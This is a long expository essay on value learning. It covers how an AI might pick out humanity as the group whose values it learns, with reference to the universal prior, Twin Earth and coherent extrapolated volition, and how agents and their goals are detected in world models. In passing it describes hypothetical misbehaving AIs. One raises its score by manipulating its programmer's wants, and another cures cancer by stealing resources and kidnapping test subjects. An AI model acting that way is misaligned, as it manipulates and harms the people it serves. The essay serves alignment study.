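# Whose values should an AI learn? Picking out humanity among possible species and simulated worlds

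## What it takes to tell an AI whose values to learn

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI infers what some people want and acts on the result. The alternative is for programmers to write the goal by hand, which goes badly for anything complicated. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, imagine a very capable system with the goal of curing cancer. The goal doesn't forbid stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects, because the people who set it left most of what they meant unsaid. Similarly, nobody can write down a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but a program can learn to recognise them from examples. Perhaps a program could learn values from data too.

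An AI that learns from people first needs a way to tell which things in the world are those people. Suppose a team builds an AI that forms its own theory of the world from raw data, and instructs it to find out what its makers want and do it. The AI receives only the text that someone types at a keyboard. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, lists several programs that would predict this typing. One simulates the typist and the surrounding room. Another simulates the whole Earth and reads off what the typist types, and a third does the same with the whole universe from the beginning of time. The last simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and reads the typing off their simulation.

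These programs can all match every letter so far while differing in who the makers are. If the last one is right, the makers are simulated on somebody else's computer. The AI's instruction is then clear, but there is more than one candidate for what "my makers" refers to.

### World models, target groups and pointers

An AI's world model is its set of weighted hypotheses about what exists and what causes its input. The target group is the beings whose values the designers want the AI to learn. A pointer is a rule for picking out the target group in each hypothesis, such as "whoever typed the input" or "the creatures whose DNA matches this file".

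*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the simplest way to tell an AI whose values to learn. The designers mark one part of the AI's world model as the model of the operator, write rules to extract preferences from that part, and use those preferences to rate the outcomes the AI could bring about. However, the mark must still identify the operator after every change in the AI's understanding. The AI may at first represent the operator as a simple reward function, and later as a changing collection of biological cells made of atoms, which in turn arise from quantum fields.

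Soares gives the example of a system whose goal is to make diamond. Its programmers think in terms of atoms, so they write a tool that searches the system's world model for carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Then the system adopts a nuclear model of physics, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no atoms as basic objects, and the tool may find no carbon anywhere. If so, the system becomes indifferent between all outcomes in its leading hypothesis, and its actions depend on the tiny probability it still gives to worlds where carbon atoms are fundamental. A pointer to people could break in the same way. If it finds nobody in the best hypothesis, a much less likely hypothesis in which it does find somebody may determine what the system does.

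The word "pointer" also has a related use in this literature. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks what the concepts in a person's head refer to in the world. If somebody wants ghosts to be happy, for example, an AI that tries to help has to work out what, if anything, that wish is about. Wentworth's question concerns the content of a value, whereas a pointer to the target group picks out whose value it is. *Finding Goals in the World Model* is closer to the second use, since it proposes identifying human values inside the AI's own world model and steering the AI's choices by them.

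### Description length and the universal prior

An AI with several hypotheses needs a weight for each. Much of the theory assumes an idealised learner that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, which treats every hypothesis as a computer program that prints the learner's input. Shorter programs start with more weight. The description length of a piece of data is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of an endless row of zeros, which has a very short description because a two-line Python loop will print it. A long record of coin flips usually has no description much shorter than the record.

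The universal prior turns these lengths into probabilities by giving each program of length L bits a weight of 2 to the power of minus L. The prior probability of a string x is the sum of the weights of all programs that print it:

m(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p that prints x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, offer a more intuitive reading. Feed the computer random bits from a fair coin in place of a program that someone wrote, and m(x) is the chance that it prints x.

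Suppose only two programs fit the data, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Coin flips produce the shorter program with probability 1/1,024 and the longer with probability 1/8,192, so the ratio of their weights is 8 to 1. After discarding every program that does not fit, the AI gives the shorter one a probability of 8/9 and the longer 1/9. Only input that the two programs predict differently can change the ratio. If both predict tomorrow's input correctly, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, and the ratio stays 8 to 1.

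Theorists like this learner because it comes with strong guarantees. It considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. If a computable process, possibly a random one, generates the input bit by bit, then the learner's expected squared errors, summed over an infinite future, are at most K(ln 2)/2, where K is the description length of the process. Hutter and colleagues credit this theorem to Solomonoff. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 347. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives a related bound that holds on every sequence. It uses log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to the bit that occurred. The total log loss of a weighted mixture of predictors never exceeds that of any member by more than minus the logarithm of that member's starting weight. For a member with the weight of a 13-bit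 program, the difference is at most 13 bits in total.

No computer can calculate this sum exactly, though, because that would require knowing which programs eventually halt, and no general method can determine that. A real computer can only approach the sum from below. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a deeper obstacle in 1963 when he showed that no computable predictor learns every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it.

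*What is ambitious value learning?* treats value learning as a problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI, and for that purpose it allows hopelessly impractical schemes, including ones with infinite computing power. The universal prior suits this kind of work because faster hardware will not fix a pointer that fails even for a learner with unlimited computation. The case for applying conclusions about such a learner to real systems is weaker, and Sterkenburg criticises the idea that the prior can serve as an ideal for machine learning. Researchers still use it, though, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) bases a theory of agents that are part of their own environment on the prior.

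Measuring description length "in a fixed programming language" also requires choosing the language. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) restates the standard result that changing the language alters description lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. But that constant can be large, and even a small one could reverse the odds in the example above. In a language where the two programs swapped lengths, odds of 8 to 1 would become 1 to 8. Neth reports the usual reply, that learners with different languages converge on the same predictions as data accumulate, but objects that computable approximations to the prior do not always converge.

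Even if the convergence holds, the reply doesn't show that a learner can find the makers, because the convergence concerns only predictions of the input. Two programs that print the same input forever make the same predictions, so two learners could agree on every future letter and never agree on which program produces them. Likewise, the error bounds limit only how often the learner is wrong about the next bit. A learner can predict the typing perfectly and still be unsure what sort of creature is typing.

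### Four worlds that fit the same evidence

Four hypothetical worlds illustrate the ambiguity. In each, the AI runs the same code and has received the same input so far.

| World | Who built the AI and typed its input | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary Earth | Human beings | Human values |
| B: a faithful simulation of Earth | Simulated human beings | The same as in A |
| C: an altered simulation of Earth | Simulated people who resemble human beings | Human values with subtle changes |
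| D: another planet | A different species that happened to write the same code | The values of that species |

Worlds A, B and C are based on Xu's list of programs. The changes in C must not yet have shown up in the input, and someone might make them on purpose to influence what the AI does. World D requires a coincidence, which gets larger as the AI reads more. An AI that has seen only a hundred bits could be on any of a great many planets. Once it has read a library of human history, D requires a species that wrote the same library, and a program that describes such a species without simply describing humans may need to be very long. More reading does not make B less likely in the same way, because a faithful simulation of Earth reproduces the library automatically. C does too, as long as its changes stay out of the text.

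The pointer "whoever typed the input" refers to someone in all four worlds. It refers to human beings in A and faithful copies of them in B, but to people with altered values in C and another species in D.

### Three meanings of "reference class"

Discussions of this problem often turn on the choice of a reference class, a term that has at least three meanings.

In statistics, a reference class is the group over which one estimates a frequency. Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a woman is to die within ten years. She is forty, she smokes, and she runs marathons. Forty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates, and the insurer cannot tell from the data alone which rate applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach raised it, and Alan Hájek gave it a well-known modern treatment.

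In anthropic reasoning, which deals with evidence about one's own place in the world, a reference class is the set of observers of which one treats oneself as a random member. If a thousand simulated AIs and one unsimulated AI all have the same evidence, an AI that counts all of them in its reference class will conclude that it is probably simulated. Other rules for reasoning about one's own location give different answers.

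People also use the phrase for the class of beings whose values count, though "target group" is a clearer name for this class. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that learns its operators' preferences, but add in a footnote that the right group might be all humans or all sapient creatures. Soares raises the cases of children, animals, future people and past people. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the set of preferences that all members share shrinks quickly as a group grows, until only abstractions such as justice and welfare remain, and these are too coarse to direct an AI.

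Confusing the target group with the anthropic class leads to a bad argument. If the AI concludes that most observers with its evidence live in worlds like C, that may be a reason to raise the probability of C. But it isn't a reason to count C's inhabitants among the beings the AI should serve, just as a lawyer can't use a city's census to work out which resident is the client.

### When a pointer succeeds

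A pointer succeeds if it picks out the intended beings in every hypothesis that has real weight, not just the most probable one, because an uncertain AI weighs all its live hypotheses by probability when it acts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI gives A a probability of 70 percent, B 10 percent, C 15 percent and D 5 percent. If its pointer is "whoever typed the input", a fifth of the weight in its decisions goes to values that its designers on Earth never meant it to have. "Real weight" has no sharp boundary. The AI can safely ignore a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million, unless the stakes in it are a million times larger than in the others.

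The criterion presupposes that someone has settled who the intended beings are. In A this seems easy, at least in outline. In D it is much less clear whether designers on Earth should want the AI to serve its actual makers or to look for humans who may not exist, and evidence cannot settle that question. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates the normative problem of choosing a target for alignment from the epistemic problem of finding out what humans want. Pointing falls between the two, because designers who have chosen humanity as the target must still get the AI to find humanity in its world model before it can study what humanity wants.

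An AI that has been told exactly whose values to learn can still misread them. Wentworth describes an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include mass graves, but overlooks a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that people want genocides hidden. More generally, people care about far more than their actions can ever demonstrate, so an AI must predict the rest from a small sample (de Font-Reaulx, 2025, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*).

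An AI could also fail in the opposite way, by learning the wrong beings' values perfectly. In world C, it could understand every wish of the people at the keyboard and serve them faithfully, alterations included. More recordings of human choices would help with Wentworth's case, but they would not help distinguish world A from world C until they included a choice that the alterations had changed.

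## Deciding which beings the word "human" should cover in other worlds

Designers who choose humanity as the target can specify it in three ways. They can describe it, for instance as all creatures with a certain genome or a certain kind of mind. They can define it by its causal relation to the AI, as in "whoever built me". Or they can use "humans" as a name for the people of the designers' own Earth, and keep that reference fixed whatever world the AI is considering. The choice makes little difference on ordinary Earth, but the three rules pick out different groups in the other test worlds. Even on Earth, "whoever built me" strictly refers to a team of engineers, so designers who want all of humanity would have to write "the species of whoever built me".

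### Names, descriptions and Twin Earth

A description refers to whoever fits it. "The first person on the Moon" refers to Neil Armstrong, but if Buzz Aldrin had climbed down the ladder first, it would have referred to Aldrin. A name, by contrast, keeps referring to the same person. When we ask what would have happened if Neil Armstrong had become a dentist, we are still talking about Armstrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines a rigid designator as an expression that designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never designates anything else.

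The philosopher Saul Kripke drew a consequence from this idea that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) explains with two names for one Roman orator. If "Cicero" and "Tully" are both rigid and name the same man in the actual world, they name the same man in every world. "Cicero is Tully" is therefore a necessary truth, even though people can learn it only by investigation. So a speaker can use a word with a fixed reference without knowing what it refers to.

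Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, made a similar point about substances. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ. Course notes from the University of Washington compare you with Oscar, your counterpart on that planet. You and Oscar are in the same psychological state when you think about what you each call "water", but your word applies to H2O and Oscar's applies to XYZ. Putnam concluded that a speaker's psychological state alone does not determine what a word means.

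World D applies the Twin Earth thought experiment to the word "human". Two teams on different planets write the same code, but each team uses "human" to mean a different species. The code doesn't determine which species an AI running it should serve.

To apply the causal rule, an AI needs a belief about its own place in the world, which a complete description of the world may not give it. In a 1979 paper on beliefs about oneself, David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Similarly, an AI could have a complete map of a universe that contains both Earth and the planet in D, with a copy of itself on each, and still not know which builders are "my" builders.

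Rigid reference is hard to give to an AI, though it looks like the safest rule for designers on Earth. Kripke's possible worlds are ways things could have gone, as discussed by people who live in the actual world, whereas the four test worlds are candidates for the actual world itself. If chemists discovered tomorrow that our own lakes had always held XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water. In the same way, if D is the actual world, the instruction "serve the people of the actual world" picks out D's inhabitants. To avoid this, Earth's designers would have to tell the AI which world they mean, probably by giving it a detailed record of Earth, and they would then be relying on a description again.

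### The three rules in the four test worlds

The table assumes that designers on ordinary Earth have somehow fixed the rigid reference to themselves and their fellow humans.

| World | Description: creatures with human bodies and minds | Causal relation: the species of whoever built me | Rigid reference: the people of ordinary Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary Earth | Human beings | Human beings | Human beings |
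| B: a faithful simulation | Simulated humans, if simulated bodies count | Simulated humans | Earth's humans, who want the same things as the simulated ones |
| C: an altered simulation | Altered people, unless the description covers the altered values | Altered people | Earth's humans, with their original values |
| D: another planet | Nobody, unless humans live elsewhere in that universe | The species that built the AI | Earth's humans, who may not exist |

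World B causes little trouble under any of the rules. In World C, only rigid reference reliably gives the answer that designers on Earth would want. The AI would struggle to act on that answer, because everything it has read about human wishes came from the altered people. A description could exclude those people only if it spelled out the values that the simulators changed, and designers who could write such a description would have much less need for value learning.

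Under rigid reference, the AI in D serves "the wrong species" whenever it obeys its builders. But nobody from Earth gave that AI any instructions. Its builders told it to serve its makers, and they presumably meant themselves. If it looked for human beings instead, it would be useless to the only people who gave it instructions. Even the claim that D's builders are not "human" depends on who is translating. Putnam, in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, wrote that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", and would add a footnote about XYZ only when his purpose required it. A lexicographer, however, should treat the two words as different in meaning.

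The causal rule still has a drawback on Earth, because an AI in world A also gives some weight to the species in D. The rule is far worse for D's builders, because their AI has the same evidence and so, under the invented probabilities used earlier, assigns only a 5 percent probability to the world they live in.

If the AI in D should serve its builders because they wanted it to, it seems the AI in C should serve the altered people, who also built their AI and wanted it to serve them. Someone who accepts the first conclusion but rejects the second needs a further reason, perhaps that the simulators altered those people to steer the AI.

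### Whether other species mean the same thing by "right"

Designers could avoid choosing a species by telling the AI to do what is right, but only if the word "right" refers to the same thing on both planets.

Some philosophers who believe in objective moral facts, notably Richard Boyd and David Brink, have compared moral words to words like "water". In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) reconstruct the view as the claim that each moral word rigidly designates the one natural property that causally regulates how humans use it. Roughly, a property causally regulates a word if contact with the property tends over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of it.

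Horgan and Timmons test the view with a moral version of Twin Earth. Suppose all humans, if they reflected perfectly, would converge on a moral theory in which only consequences matter. Martians have institutions and a moral vocabulary much like ours, but they would converge on a theory of duties. If "right" works like "water", the human word and the Martian word name different properties. A human who says breaking a certain promise is right then doesn't contradict a Martian who says it is wrong. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly mistaken, since the two species would translate each other's moral words and argue about the promise. They call a theory of meaning chauvinistic when it ties a word so closely to one group's usage that real disagreements disappear. They find the same problem within our species. Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed about whether governments may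 fund welfare, and more reflection seemed unlikely to make them agree.

According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defenders of objective moral facts usually explain away the intuition that the two species disagree or look for a better theory of moral language. Jorn Sonderholm tried to discredit the intuition in 2013, and Horgan and Timmons replied in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. If the comparison with water is correct, "do what is right" leads an AI in D to the values of D's species, much as the causal rule does. If Horgan and Timmons are correct, the instruction means the same on both planets, but the AI would still have to work out how to follow it. They argue that the moral platitudes everyone accepts are too thin to determine what moral words refer to.

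In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argues that "right" stands for one enormous computation that human brains perform but nobody can write down. It checks whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else. It also covers the arguments that would change a person's mind. The speaker's current wishes are not an input, so killing would still be wrong even if someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people.

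*Morality as Fixed Computation*, which Yudkowsky wrote soon afterwards, applies this to an AI whose goal is "do what I want". Suppose the AI scores 20 for supplying 20 units of something its programmer weakly wants, and 60 for supplying 30 units of something the programmer strongly wants. It can raise its score by making the programmer strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms. Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, the first calculates the sum, while the second calculates what it will itself display, so any answer it displays is correct. An AI that does whatever people want resembles the second calculator, and Yudkowsky wants one that finds and answers the question people are already asking. This amounts to rigid reference to values, whereas the earlier rule used rigid reference to people.

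Critics objected that this makes ethics parochial. Evolution could have produced many other computations, and Yudkowsky seems to favour this one only because he has it. He does not expect morality to extend to all possible minds, and he thinks no argument would move a machine that cares only about paperclips. But he denies that human morality is therefore arbitrary. He imagines a species, the Pebblesorters, who care only about arranging pebbles in heaps of prime size. He calls this "p-right", and humans and Pebblesorters can agree that it is p-right but not right. A human deciding whether to do what is right or what is p-right uses human standards, including her sense of what counts as arbitrary.

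Horgan and Timmons count this absence of disagreement as a defect. The Pebblesorters are an easy case for Yudkowsky because few people would translate "p-right" as "right". The Martians are a harder case because they have promises and duties and would argue with us about them. We don't know whether the species in D would be more like the Pebblesorters or the Martians.

World C raises a different problem for the view. Tom McCabe, commenting on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, asked whether an AI should follow people's earlier preferences or their new ones if "the Dark Lords of the Matrix" reprogrammed everyone to like murder. The philosopher Toby Ord asked where each person's fixed question comes from, and whether people whose preferences change meant something else by "should" before the change. Yudkowsky has a good answer if the reprogramming happens after the AI has fixed on its question,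 but in World C it happened before. The altered people use "right" to refer to their own altered computation, which is as fixed for them as ours is for us.

### Living people, past people and animals

Even on ordinary Earth, designers have to decide whether all human beings count, and whether only human beings do. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky published in 2004. An AI following it works out what people would want if they knew everything it knows, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, and then acts where most of them would agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, illustrates extrapolation with a friend who asks for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring lemonade because your friend would ask for it if they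 could see inside. The AI prevents humans from being turned into paperclips because nearly all extrapolated humans would object, but it leaves pizza toppings alone because they would not agree about those.

The beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates are its extrapolation base. Yudkowsky's base is all living humans, including infants and tribes that have never heard of AI. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

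- It could be a mistake to include them, and if it is right to include them, extrapolated humans will decide to do so.
- Extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences. They might vote to become rulers over other suffering animals.
- Animals do not sponsor the project and cannot withdraw their support. "Everyone alive now" is a boundary that people can settle on without a long negotiation.

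Arbital acknowledges that the first two reasons would also justify extrapolating only the builders' wishes. The builders could say that they might be wrong to include the rest of humanity, and that if they are right to include it, their own extrapolated wishes will do so. The argument therefore depends on the third reason, which also excludes the dead because they cannot protest. Infants cannot protest either, but they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might object, and ignoring powerless living people seems unkind.

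This argument is about who has a stake in a particular project and could make trouble for it. In world D those people belong to the other species, and in C they are the altered people. The reasons for choosing "all living humans" concern the builders' relations with the people around them, even though the phrase sounds like a description. A builder in D who followed the same reasoning would choose a different base.

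The boundary is also less obvious than Arbital suggests. One reader replied on the same page with alternatives such as every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, future generations, or people weighted by their present influence. The reader argued that equal votes are an odd choice if the purpose is to avoid conflict, because they take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

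A wide base also has dangers. Suppose the people in it bargain over the outcome, and a lottery makes one of them dictator if they fail to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that if 1 percent of them truly want a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, the threat of the lottery lets that 1 percent demand everything. Yudkowsky accepted in 2023 that this rules out such a lottery as the starting point for bargaining. Arbital describes a safeguard in which extrapolated versions of the project's contributors get a single yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power.

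### The case for including all sentient beings

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that extrapolating only human values is unjustified in the same way as extrapolating only men's. If a laboratory extrapolated only its chief executive's values, or only men's, the people included might, after ideal reflection, care about everyone else as much as themselves, but few people would accept the risk that they might not. Relying on humans' extrapolated goodwill towards animals carries a similar but greater risk, because people generally care more about those who are close and similar to them, and humans already cause immense suffering in factory farms for what Moret regards as an almost negligible pleasure.

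Moret therefore proposes sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, which directly takes into account the interests of all sentient beings. The main reason is the scale of the harm that could otherwise occur. A civilisation run by an AI that neglected other minds might spread wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets. It might also create vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer, as parts of its own software or in simulations of human history. Moret considers the reasons for the proposal strong but accepts that practical considerations could outweigh them.

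The comparison with men works against the argument that extrapolated humans will include animals if that is right, because the same argument would justify extrapolating only men and leaving them to include women. It is weaker against Arbital's political argument, because women can object to being left out and animals cannot. But Arbital's proposal already includes infants and uncontacted tribes partly out of decency, and it is hard to see why decency should apply only to humans. The worry about strange preferences is more serious, though it applies mainly to giving animals a vote. An AI could give weight to a pig's interest in not suffering without working out what an extrapolated pig would want for the future.

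In the test worlds, this proposal replaces the description "human" with "sentient". If simulated people are sentient, the new description picks out somebody in all four worlds, and the species in D is no longer the wrong one. But the altered people in C count too, and a group that can run simulations could make its values count for more by creating more minds that share them.

### Human values as a product of evolution

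A recent essay, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, draws the boundary differently, by defining human values through the science of why people have the moral intuitions they do. It criticizes coherent extrapolated volition as too vague, since nobody knows whether the extrapolation converges or whether it has only one end point. Moral intuitions rank only some outcomes. People's intuitions are firmly against killing all humans and in favour of fairness, but they give little guidance on subjects far from the conditions in which they evolved, so many different goals for an AI are compatible with them.

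On this account, an AI is a tool, part of what biologists call the extended phenotype of the species that made it, like a beaver's dam. Moral intuitions evolved to help social animals cooperate with other evolved creatures that have interests of their own. The account also treats it as a category error to extend moral weight to a machine that its makers can design to want only their good, and a dangerous error if it leads people to give power to machines that are not fully aligned. A person uploaded to a computer does have moral weight, because evolution produced that person's motives. The account leaves open how to count several copies of one upload.

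The definition could help in world C by counting the values that natural selection gave people and excluding those that a simulator added. The AI could use evolutionary theory to notice values that don't fit. But the author describes human intuitions as fuzzy and approximate, so a small alteration could easily pass as ordinary variation. Simulated people in world B resemble uploads if someone copied them from Earth, but it is less clear whether they count as human if their entire evolutionary history took place inside a computer.

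The essay explicitly makes claims only about what humans tend to judge and what serves their fitness, not about what is morally right, which limits what it can settle about the base. Moret's sentient software would suffer whether or not it had ancestors, and a theory of why humans might ignore that suffering does not show that designers should ignore it.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider whether the evolutionary origin of our values counts against them. They adapt an example from Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection worked like the pill, since it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce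 whether or not those values were correct.

The most ambitious version of the argument is that all our values are deeply mistaken and we have no way to correct them. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory would not solve the problem, because that choice would also rest on a value judgement. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what we believe because of it. One could also avoid the conclusion by holding, as Sharon Street does, that moral facts depend on the attitudes of the creatures who make moral judgements. If we had evolved differently, the moral facts would then have been different too, and the species in D would have its own.

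Narrower arguments are harder to dismiss. Dale and Saad cite work that targets our tendency to favour our own species, and they note that debunking it would leave a gap in our views on the relative standing of humans and AIs. The gap would matter to a designer who leaves out animals and digital minds because humans seem more important, since natural selection could have given the species in D the same opinion of itself. It would not matter much to a designer who starts from living people because they are the ones who have to agree to the project.

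## Finding agents in a world model and inferring what they want

Once designers have chosen a target group, they still have to get the AI to find its members. Suppose the AI's best hypothesis about the world is a program that simulates physics. The program tracks particles or fields, applies the same rules to a brain as to a chair, and has no variable for a person. Game theory avoids this difficulty because its models begin with a list of players and give each player a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the player wants it.

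*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) illustrates the problem with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update according to a fixed rule. Someone who looks at a large grid of black and white cells can't tell which patterns are agents or what they prefer. According to *The AI is the model*, a forum post on value learning, wants are just as hard to find. If Charlie wants to go to the gym, the AI needs concepts of "go" and "gym" as well as Charlie. These concepts appear only at some level of abstraction, and there is no single correct level.

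Several proposed procedures start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, which is the better method for a falling stone. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predict what such an agent would do. This usually works better for an animal.

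### Preferences as an explanation of a physical pattern

Oesterheld combines the intentional stance with Bayes' rule. Take any pattern s in a finite set of cells at time step i, and any utility function u over complete histories of the world. Now imagine that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u had decided what to put in those cells. The better s serves u, the more likely the chooser would have been to pick it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that u is what the pattern wants:

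P(u | s at i) = P(s at i | u) × P(u) / P(s at i)

The prior over goals, P(u), can be the universal prior. Oesterheld accepts that a physical world contains only the pattern, with no "true intentions" behind it, and uses the imaginary chooser to make the question precise.

The formula doesn't imply that nearly every object wants to increase entropy, roughly the disorder of the world, just because nearly every object does. Given a goal, the probabilities of all the patterns that could fill the same cells add up to 1. If a million patterns serve the goal equally well, each has a probability of at most one in a million, so finding one of them is little evidence for that goal. For a pattern with no apparent purpose, the formula should assign most of the probability to utility functions that are indifferent between all histories.

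Oesterheld averages the utility functions each pattern might have, weighted by their probabilities, and adds up the results for every pattern at every time step, so he never has to decide which patterns are agents. He wants to formalize preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy the preferences of everyone who has any. Designers who wanted the AI to serve only humans would have to add a pointer to humans.

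The sum is impossible to compute, and it requires a theory of rational choice, which philosophers disagree about. Oesterheld also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate it. Overlapping patterns make this worse, because the sum counts a person and that same person plus part of a nearby chair as separate patterns.

### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a system's behaviour alone to estimate whether it is an agent or a device. A device maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent has a goal and tends to choose actions that achieve it. Starting from even odds, they calculate the probability that the system is an agent as G / (G + D), where G is the probability of the observed behaviour under a weighted mixture of agents and D is its probability under a weighted mixture of devices.

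A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent because "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple a description as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo also just reacts to its input, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device, which reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move, or as an agent, which heads for one of the balloons with occasional errors. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1.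 Because the blue balloon was hard to reach, the odds also favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to get there instead of the necessary 36.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The method clearly classified it as an agent if agents could switch goals, but as a device if each agent had to keep one goal throughout. The classification therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer has thought of, and Orseau and colleagues accept that it is relative to the observer.

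In an invented example, an object can step towards or away from a light, and all 20 of its steps are towards the light. The fair-coin hypothesis takes no bits to specify.

| Hypothesis | Description length | Probability of each observed step | Odds against the fair coin | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object moves at random, like a fair coin | 0 bits | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.04% |
| The object is an agent that wants to reach the light | 8 bits | 0.9 | 498 to 1 | 20% |
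| A mechanical rule turns the object towards the brighter side | 6 bits | 0.9 | 1,992 to 1 | 80% |

The agent hypothesis gives all 20 steps a probability of 0.9^20, or about 0.12, while the coin gives them about one in a million. Even after a penalty of 2^8, the agent is favored over the coin by about 500 to 1. The mechanical rule makes the same predictions as the agent with two fewer bits, so it is favored over the agent by 4 to 1. More steps towards the light would not change the odds between the agent and the rule, but a sheet of glass in front of the light might, if an agent would walk around the glass and the rule would push the object against it.

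The universal prior weakens the contrast between agents and devices. Some device programs contain a general planner that can pursue any goal, so a device can imitate any agent with only a fixed increase in program length. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a prior that also penalises long computations. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with it holding beliefs about hidden facts and acting optimally on them, rather than comparing predictions. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for locating an AI's creators, covered in a later section, uses its own measure of agency.

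### Testing whether a system would adapt

A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe perfectly. Judged only by what it does, the rock could pass for an agent that wants to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise this case against Orseau's method in *Discovering Agents* and propose a causal test, which defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

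Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75 percent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time, and one that chooses left gets it 30 percent of the time. The test has three stages:

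1. Change how one part of the system works, hold everything else fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change over many trials. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts to choose left. If the ice now usually reverses its steps, it also changes its choice.
2. Cut the links that lead onward from each part. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. It does still adapt to changes in how its position leads to cheese, even when nothing further depends on getting the cheese, so cheese is the goal.
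3. Cut the effects of the mouse's own choice. The mouse stops adapting, which confirms that it was adapting for the sake of those effects.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms identify the correct agents and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that experimenters can alter every part of the system. A thermostat does not count as an agent by itself, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

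The test could separate the two hypotheses about the light-seeking object. Suppose light charges its battery, and we rewire it so that darkness does instead. Given time to learn, the object will move to the dark if it wants a full battery, but stay near the light if it follows a fixed rule.

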